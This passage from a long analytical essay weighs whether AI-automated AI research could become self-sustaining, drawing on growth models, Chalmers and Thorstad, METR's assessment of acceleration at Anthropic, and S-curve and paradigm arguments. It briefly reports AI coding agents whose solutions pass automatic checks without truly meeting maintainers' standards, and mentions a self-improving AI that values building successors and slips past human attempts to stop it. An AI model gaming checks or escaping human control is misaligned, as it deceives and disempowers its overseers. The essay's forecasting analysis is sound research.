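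The data cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every firm in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, because the regression absorbs a constant error, but a ratio that drifted over the decade could badly distort the −0.10 in particular. The 2.58 is also in doubt because adding training computation to the regression reversed the result, when it should not have changed it if raw computing power were the right input.

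Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms ease this bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds for experiments that aim at a fixed level of capability, but not for tests that must come close to the scale of the current largest model, because a run of that size uses the same share of the chips as before.

Running automated researchers, which the field calls inference, also requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one problem, so it may not hold more widely. OpenAI reported in July 2026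 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently finds the help worth paying for, but that is little evidence of how long the returns will last.

Researchers disagree about whether data will run short. Beren Millidge attributes most algorithmic progress to better data, in which case data could become the scarce input. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as having more data, so data should not run short. Laboratories can probably benefit only once from filtering the text that models learn from, but AI systems may be able to help build the practice environments that models use in later training.

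Training computation would become a bottleneck if better algorithms helped only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries add nothing until training computation increases. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected scale to keep growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

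The supply of chips will probably not stay fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, adding further feedback loops to the condition. These loops are slower than software research and depend on customers continuing to want what AI produces.

### Faster research without a faster world

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and so feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The condition for efficiency to accelerate includes only the narrow ones. A laboratory's systems could therefore keep getting better at optimising code, where a computer can check each result, without becoming much better at work that is hard to check.

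Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they continue to benefit from each efficiency gain. Suppose the sum for efficiency is 1.1, but every 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent. The sum for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so their growth slows while efficiency growth accelerates. AI research would speed up, but this would hardly be a singularity, since most human affairs could continue.

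Chalmers made much the same distinction in 2010 between a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming, and the capacities we care about. Those capacities explode only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one. Chalmers thought the ability to do science was more likely to grow with it than the capacity to be happy.

AI's help will also be uneven within research, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each make up half of the computing bill, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the bill from 100 to 55. Making it free cuts the bill to 50, so efficiency can at most double before the other process stalls progress. Some components are also close to a natural limit. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can only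 become twice as fast. A sum above one today may therefore mean a burst of progress rather than a lasting explosion.

### How near the loop is to sustaining itself

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product:

(return to research) × (effect of C on research effort) × (effect of A on C) > 1.

The return to research is again λ/β. When A grows at a steady rate, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training computation by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The acceleration then sustains itself if one extra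 point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies could not show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded, whereas the threshold rate would have produced a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

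Both figures are uncertain. The fourfold gain comes from a survey of Anthropic staff for the release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. If labour makes up a third of research costs, which is one estimate for training models, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. The 9 per cent figure is an average since early 2025, and the current value may be higher because the effect of each point has probably been rising.

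The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency improves. Estimates of this vary widely, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover the whole process of building a model. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
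| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, as OpenAI's hundredfold rise in coding inference suggests, and that would raise the threshold again.

Another way of estimating the missing number gives a lower figure. Estimates from 2023 imply that, for the work AI does, one more index point is as useful as roughly 15 to 30 per cent more inference computing. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. For the effect to reach 15 per cent, inference would have to take up between half and all of that spending. The companies have not published the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

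Tadepalli's calibration is closer to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which in this model requires returns above one for both efficiency (how much research each chip can do) and capability (the range of tasks AI can perform). The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both ranges are wide and include values below one. In simulations over those ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49 per cent of the time. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so 49 per cent is not an overall probability.

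On present evidence the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the estimates could easily be off by more than the margin. In its note, METR calls its calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR has since attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI help with coding. But progress can speed up even with a sum below one, as long as a company keeps adding staff and chips.

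### Chalmers, Thorstad and the size of the sum

If generations are equally long, Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to a sum of at least one. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to get far beyond human intelligence. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but answers them only briefly. He argues that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence should lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and that even among humans, a small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing of importance.

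Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the Turing example for two reasons, both of them right. The example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. At best, the example gives the elasticity at one date, but the thesis requires it to stay high over many generations.

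Thorstad's own case against explosive growth is harder to assess. He first argues that the burden of proof falls on those who predict it, because growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that growth runs into physical limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

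The semiconductor industry is Thorstad's leading example of ideas becoming harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, its research productivity fell eighteenfold, and chip capacity kept doubling every two years only because research effort rose to match. But capacity doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, a return of about five doublings of capacity per doubling of effort. If chips had been able to do that research themselves, in proportion to their capacity, that return would have been easily enough for acceleration. The Jones model already includes diminishing returns, as β, and they prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the extra research that better AI supplies. Returns to AI research may be far lower than those in semiconductors, or may fall as the easy discoveries run out, unless a new paradigm opens up more.

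Thorstad's strongest point is about bottlenecks. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot shrink, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, even if the rest shrinks to nothing. Experiments would be such a bottleneck if Whitfill and Wu's figure of −0.10 is right, but not if their figure of 2.58 is.

Physical limits are less likely to prevent an intelligence explosion in the near term. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, but the explosion Eth and Davidson describe would not require better chips. Physics surely rules out infinite growth, as Chalmers accepts, but it leaves room for intelligence far beyond the human level.

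As evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power, Thorstad cites chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, where exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. The Epoch index also rises by roughly equal steps each time computing power multiplies by a given factor, and Cunningham and colleagues can use either the index or its exponential without changing the result, because a different scale makes one elasticity in the loop larger and the other smaller by the same factor. The important quantity is how much more research the better system can do. Thorstad is right, though, that anyone who claims "intelligence" will grow a thousandfold should explain what that would mean.

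Thorstad's objections undermine confident forecasts of a long explosion, because nobody has shown that the sum would stay above one as AI improves by many orders of magnitude. But they do not show that the sum is below one now, or that it could not rise above one for long enough to matter.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational rather than technical. People might not want to build such systems, or might prevent others from doing so, and the systems themselves might decline to build successors. He allowed that a single system that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors could get past all these obstacles if it came first. If it came later, other AI systems might already be able to control it. The elasticities don't account for these obstacles, since they apply only if somebody keeps running the loop.

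## What measurements of AI research show so far

The data needed to tell whether the loop is accelerating can only come from the few companies that train the largest models, and those companies choose what to publish. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's language model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

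### Eight times as much code

Lines of code are easy to count but are a weak measure of progress. A model may use more lines than a person would to solve the same problem, and when code takes less work to write, people write programs they would not have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so it did not save four years of labour. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

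Coding is also only part of research. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argued that eight times the code still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. In a simple model, researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and their output is the square root of the product of the two amounts of work. Eight times the code then raises output by the square root of eight, or 2.8 times. If coding takes only a third of their time, the gain is the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree. One reader objected that faster coding may let a company test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

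Surveys of engineers leave the size of the productivity gain uncertain. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic staff reported a median fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what exactly the question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about an earlier survey of model use at Anthropic, including its sample size and framing, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

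Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower. It began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) do not trust the results, as they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so leaving them out understates the benefit.

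Anthropic's controlled tests avoid some of these problems. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

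Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and its researchers in choosing what to work on. To measure it, the company took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had chosen a wrong direction, and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had made a mistake, the 64 per cent does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise over five months is more informative, though it depends on one model grading another.

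### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

These studies all measure the work that goes into research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the result, which is how quickly the models improve, and it drew on unusual access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free in the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

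The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

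When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are much the same quantities needed to test the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Outsiders therefore cannot use METR's data to check whether that condition is met.

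The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private statements had already differed. Brinsa reports that in August the company stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

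Outside analysts have reinterpreted the graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models' scores keep rising at the faster rate, which rules out that explanation but not a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted that combination and got a slope after Mythos 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks later. With so few models and such wide error bars, the data do not strongly favour any one of these explanations.

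### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, as dprkay points out, and a third favoured an explanation given in the public text only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

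The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes an alternative explanation based on the timing of each company's speedup. On the public version of the index, the leading edge of AI began to advance about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's models produced nearly all of that change. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by about the same factor, but more than a year later. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic was late in applying the same training method at scale. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, also credits reasoning models for an earlier acceleration that it found on three of four measures of capability.

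This is a good explanation of why the pace changed in late 2025, and METR partly agrees with it. METR's claim about AI concerns a later date. A new training method could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have sustained it after the first gains ran out. But METR's reasons for believing this are redacted. If coding agents alone can double a laboratory's pace, we would also expect a second change at OpenAI, whose researchers use them heavily too. None is visible yet, although OpenAI's use has grown so fast in recent months that its effects may not have reached the models.

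### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes METR's conclusion is correct and calculates in three steps how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first separates algorithms from training computation. A model's capability depends on the two multiplied together, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the total doubles from two to four while training computation still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, their progress has to become 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

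The second step treats researchers' labour and computing power for experiments as separate inputs. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If computing power stays on its old path, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. In the last step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Months of faster research use up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed today is higher, perhaps ten times what it would be without AI. Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, not that there are ten times as many staff, because large teams get in one another's way.

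The estimate depends heavily on the input. The table applies the first two steps to the range of METR's figures. This assumes that algorithms and training computation used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
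| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the labour figure in the third row falls from 7.8 to about 6. Cotra notes that the tenfold result matches the speed-up of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff reported in October. That agreement deserves little weight, because the staff were voting with emoji reactions in an office chat and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even with these uncertainties, labour has to speed up by more than progress does, as long as it is only one of several inputs and the others continue on their previous trends.

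### Credit for the chips

The other inputs may not have kept to their old paths, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Computing power here means the chips that run experiments, not those that train the final model. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas ready to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them K times the computing power. If it does, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55 per cent of this speed-up and computing power for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent to AI and 36 per cent to computing power.

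It also removes most of the need for tenfold labour. If computing power rises in step, labour has to speed up only as much as algorithmic progress does. For METR's main estimate, that means 2.8 times, compared with 7.8 times if the speedup is squared, as Cotra does.

METR's interviews give some support for this. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. More experiments generally need more chips. METR's confident statement about computing power concerns training runs, so experiments may still have used more of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, but that total does not show how much went to experiments. Computing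 power for research could explain an acceleration only if its growth were faster than before October 2025, and the public figures cannot confirm that.

The proportional rise in computing power also depends on the assumption that additional chips cost no more than the first ones. In practice, Anthropic must buy them or take them from training and its customers. Tadepalli recognises this weakness, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument. By that account, AI's share would return to 80 per cent only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

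Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made ideas easier to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips, and METR's 80 per cent is defensible. Tadepalli's split is better for estimating how much faster research would go if the supply of chips did not respond. In the example with K at 2.8, labour alone would speed up algorithmic progress 1.8 times but overall progress only about 1.4 times, and the smaller number is the relevant one for self-sustaining acceleration.

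Better data could narrow the dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their computing power. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how computing power was divided between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

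### Discoveries that outsiders can count

For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted every public data series they could find on research results and looked for changes in slope. By August 2026, the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. New results in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, though these are harder to count objectively. The discovery of optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

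Optimisations matter most here, because finding more efficient ways to train a model is a large part of AI research. The result also seems inconsistent with Claude's 52-fold speed-up, but the different starting points may explain this. Anthropic's test begins with code that a skilled person can make four times faster in an afternoon, so it evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement. An attempt to beat a public record starts from the best result experts have reached. An AI system can be far better than people at removing obvious inefficiencies and still improve the best known methods only slowly.

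The study could also have missed important discoveries. Companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and Cunningham and Rush say that unpublished discoveries are quite plausible. Discoveries of security flaws are more likely to be disclosed, because whoever finds a flaw usually has to tell someone to get it fixed. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now repairing them.

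### A higher speed or a rising speed

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the slopes of two straight lines, one before October 2025 and one after, so it describes a single change of pace. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, three years would bring as much progress as six years did before. If it doubled again each year, they would bring as much as fourteen. Cotra thinks continued acceleration is a reasonable default, because better models should speed up the researchers further, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

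The data cover too short a period to show which kind of growth this is. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the earlier one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice it, which would suggest that it is still rising, but allows that the pattern may be noise. The index could also hide a change, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and this may tend to produce straight lines. Existing tests are running out of hard questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

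Other researchers think the curves show progress slowing. METR also tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a position paper, fits an S-curve to those data and puts the steepest point in the past. This is a strong claim, because the steepest point is halfway to the ceiling, and a quantity past it can never double again. Task lengths have recently doubled three times, from about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Epoch AI applied a stricter test to its own curves than a good fit to past data, comparing how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it.

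It is also unclear how much higher benchmark scores matter in practice. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed one popular coding benchmark's automatic checks would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

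Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding too. Even if the pace keeps rising, that will not show that AI can sustain the acceleration on its own, because Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing fourfold a year.

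## How one technological paradigm gives way to the next

METR's measurements at Anthropic cover about two and a half years, during which the company built AI in much the same way, by training a very large neural network on a great deal of data and then tuning it. A method like this presumably reaches its limits eventually. The pace of progress then depends on whether another method is ready to replace it, and on who or what finds that method.

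### How engineers settle on a paradigm

In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi applied Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm to technology. For Dosi, a technological paradigm is a model of the thing engineers are making, such as a microprocessor, together with the problems they see in it, such as how to shrink its parts and raise its computing capacity. Working on those problems leads engineers toward some improvements and away from others. Dosi called the resulting line of gradual improvements a technological trajectory.

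Progress along a trajectory tends to follow an S-curve. It is slow at first, while producers and customers learn what the product is good for. Once they settle on a dominant design, everyone works on the same parts and improvements come quickly. Later the easy improvements run out, and each further gain takes more effort than the last. A rival technology that was not worth pursuing earlier can now attract money and talent without being better at the start, especially if it avoids an obstacle that engineers cannot remove with their existing methods.

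Which paradigm wins depends on more than engineering. According to the summary in STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi thought that economic and institutional forces influence which paradigm people select and promote, but that nobody can predict the outcome with a mathematical model. He rejected two simpler accounts, one in which the market picks from technologies already on offer and one in which technology advances regardless of economic activity. He also conceded that the analogy with science might be loose. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) later used paradigms and trajectories to explain how firms learn within national systems of innovation, which allows for different countries to follow different trajectories.

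### From written rules to agents

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) applies Kuhn's framework to AI and describes a series of paradigms, each of which stalled at an obstacle that the next one overcame.

| Paradigm | Source of the machine's knowledge | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 1950s and 1960s | The rules of a game | Most real problems need knowledge of the world |
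| Expert systems, to the late 1980s | Rules that specialists dictated | Extracting the rules took years, and large systems were brittle |
| Machine learning, from the late 1980s | Examples in databases | People had to turn raw data into labelled features |
| Deep learning | Raw images, sound and text | Each system did one task, and its knowledge did not transfer |
| Pretrained models | Most of what people have put on the internet | Nobody can fully explain or trust the output |

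At each step people did less of the preparation by hand. They stopped writing the rules, then stopped choosing the features, and then stopped building a separate system for every task. The later steps also relied on data from outside AI research. Machine learning needed databases that companies kept for other purposes, and pretraining needed writing that people had published online for their own reasons. People who expect runaway progress can extend the sequence to a point where AI might design the learning methods too, but automating a laboratory's research does not by itself create the next such source of data.

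Dhar expects the current paradigm to give way as well, and warns that "we should not assume that we have converged on the 'right paradigm'". That seems a sensible default, though not every failure ends a paradigm. Dhar cites, for example, ChatGPT misreading the "it" in a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase. Later models of the same general kind handle such sentences easily.

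Since 2023 the most discussed obstacle has been the supply of good text, which some researchers expect to run out later this decade. Laboratories have responded with reasoning models and with agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. They train both largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so the method worked only once pretrained models were good enough to succeed some of the time. For this reason *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes the breakthrough as substantially one of data.

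Whether this amounts to a new paradigm depends partly on the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, reserves "paradigm shift" for changes as large as a completely new architecture or training procedure. It counts reasoning, tool use and even continual learning (learning that goes on after training ends) as evolutions of the present paradigm. The question is harder to settle by Dosi's definition. The artefact is still a large transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with parameters that stay fixed after training. But the problems have changed, since engineers now spend much of their effort building practice tasks and ways of checking answers, and the report says the later stages of training have begun to overtake pretraining in their use of computing power.

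It is hard to tell how much further a current paradigm can go. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, was sceptical in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if a human-like learner were really close, training on checkable outcomes would be "doomed". Less than a year later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030, largely because of how far that kind of training had gone in mathematics.

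### Kurzweil's stack of S-curves

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that when a paradigm exhausts its potential for exponential growth, a shift to another lets that growth continue, so progress as a whole does not level off. In his account, people use the best tools of one stage to build the next, so the shifts come faster and faster. People also put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

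The main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They span five paradigms: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 United States census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil predicted that engineers would have to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 and that other methods would keep computing power growing.

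Growth continued, but the computing record fits a steady exponential better than continued acceleration. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, doubling every 1.7 years. On Kurzweil's trend, the doubling time should by now be well under a year, although his measure of computing is not identical to theirs.

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology in general. He claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This figure seems to count each decade at the pace it ends with. If the pace doubles smoothly, the total is just under 15,000. But no one has defined a year of progress for technology in general. A relay machine and a microchip fit on one graph because speed per dollar means the same thing for both, but there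 is no such common scale for an expert system and a language model.

Progress continues across paradigms only if each one has a successor with a higher ceiling that arrives before the old method has been flat for long. The long-run growth pattern then depends on how quickly successors arrive. Suppose each paradigm raises the ceiling tenfold. If a new one arrives every twenty years, the ceiling grows exponentially. If the gaps start at twenty years and double each time, growth slows but never stops. If they halve each time, infinitely many paradigms fit into forty years, and the ceiling reaches infinity at a fixed date. Kurzweil's law is milder than this last case, because a rate that doubles every decade is finite at every date, and Kurzweil writes that growth rates "remain finite".

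If each new paradigm raises the ceiling by less than the one before, the whole series can itself form an S-curve. The physicist Theodore Modis is the best-known critic to take this view. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) notes that Modis fitted a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, to 28 historical milestones and used it to date future ones. If Modis is right, the milestones should eventually come further apart. But his argument and Kurzweil's both depend on someone's choice of milestones. People know recent history in more detail, so they are likely to list more milestones from it, and such a list will show acceleration whether or not progress sped up.

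The succession of faster airliners stopped with the jet. Jets replaced propellers in the late 1950s, and most passengers have flown at about the same speed since. Engineers built a faster successor, Concorde, but too few people would pay to fly on it. In computing, new technologies have so far continued to succeed old ones, but one long run in one industry is weak evidence for a general law.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

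One might hope to settle the matter by looking for the first signs of levelling off. The logistic curve shows why this is difficult. Let x grow at the rate

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K),

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. If x starts at 1, the solution is

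x = K / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−r·t)).

The table uses r = 0.5 and compares two ceilings with plain exponential growth.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 16 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

At time 4 the ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but the curves differ by only 6 per cent, too little to show up in most data on technology. The difference is obvious by time 12, but the lower curve is then well past its steepest point, at time 9.2. The higher curve reaches its steepest point at time 13.8. A tenfold error about the ceiling therefore moves the steepest point by less than five units of time, so a forecaster who is roughly right about when growth will peak can still be badly wrong about how far it will go.

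### Three waves of AI systems

Jin and colleagues tried to find the ceiling for AI. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, to which they fitted a sum of logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

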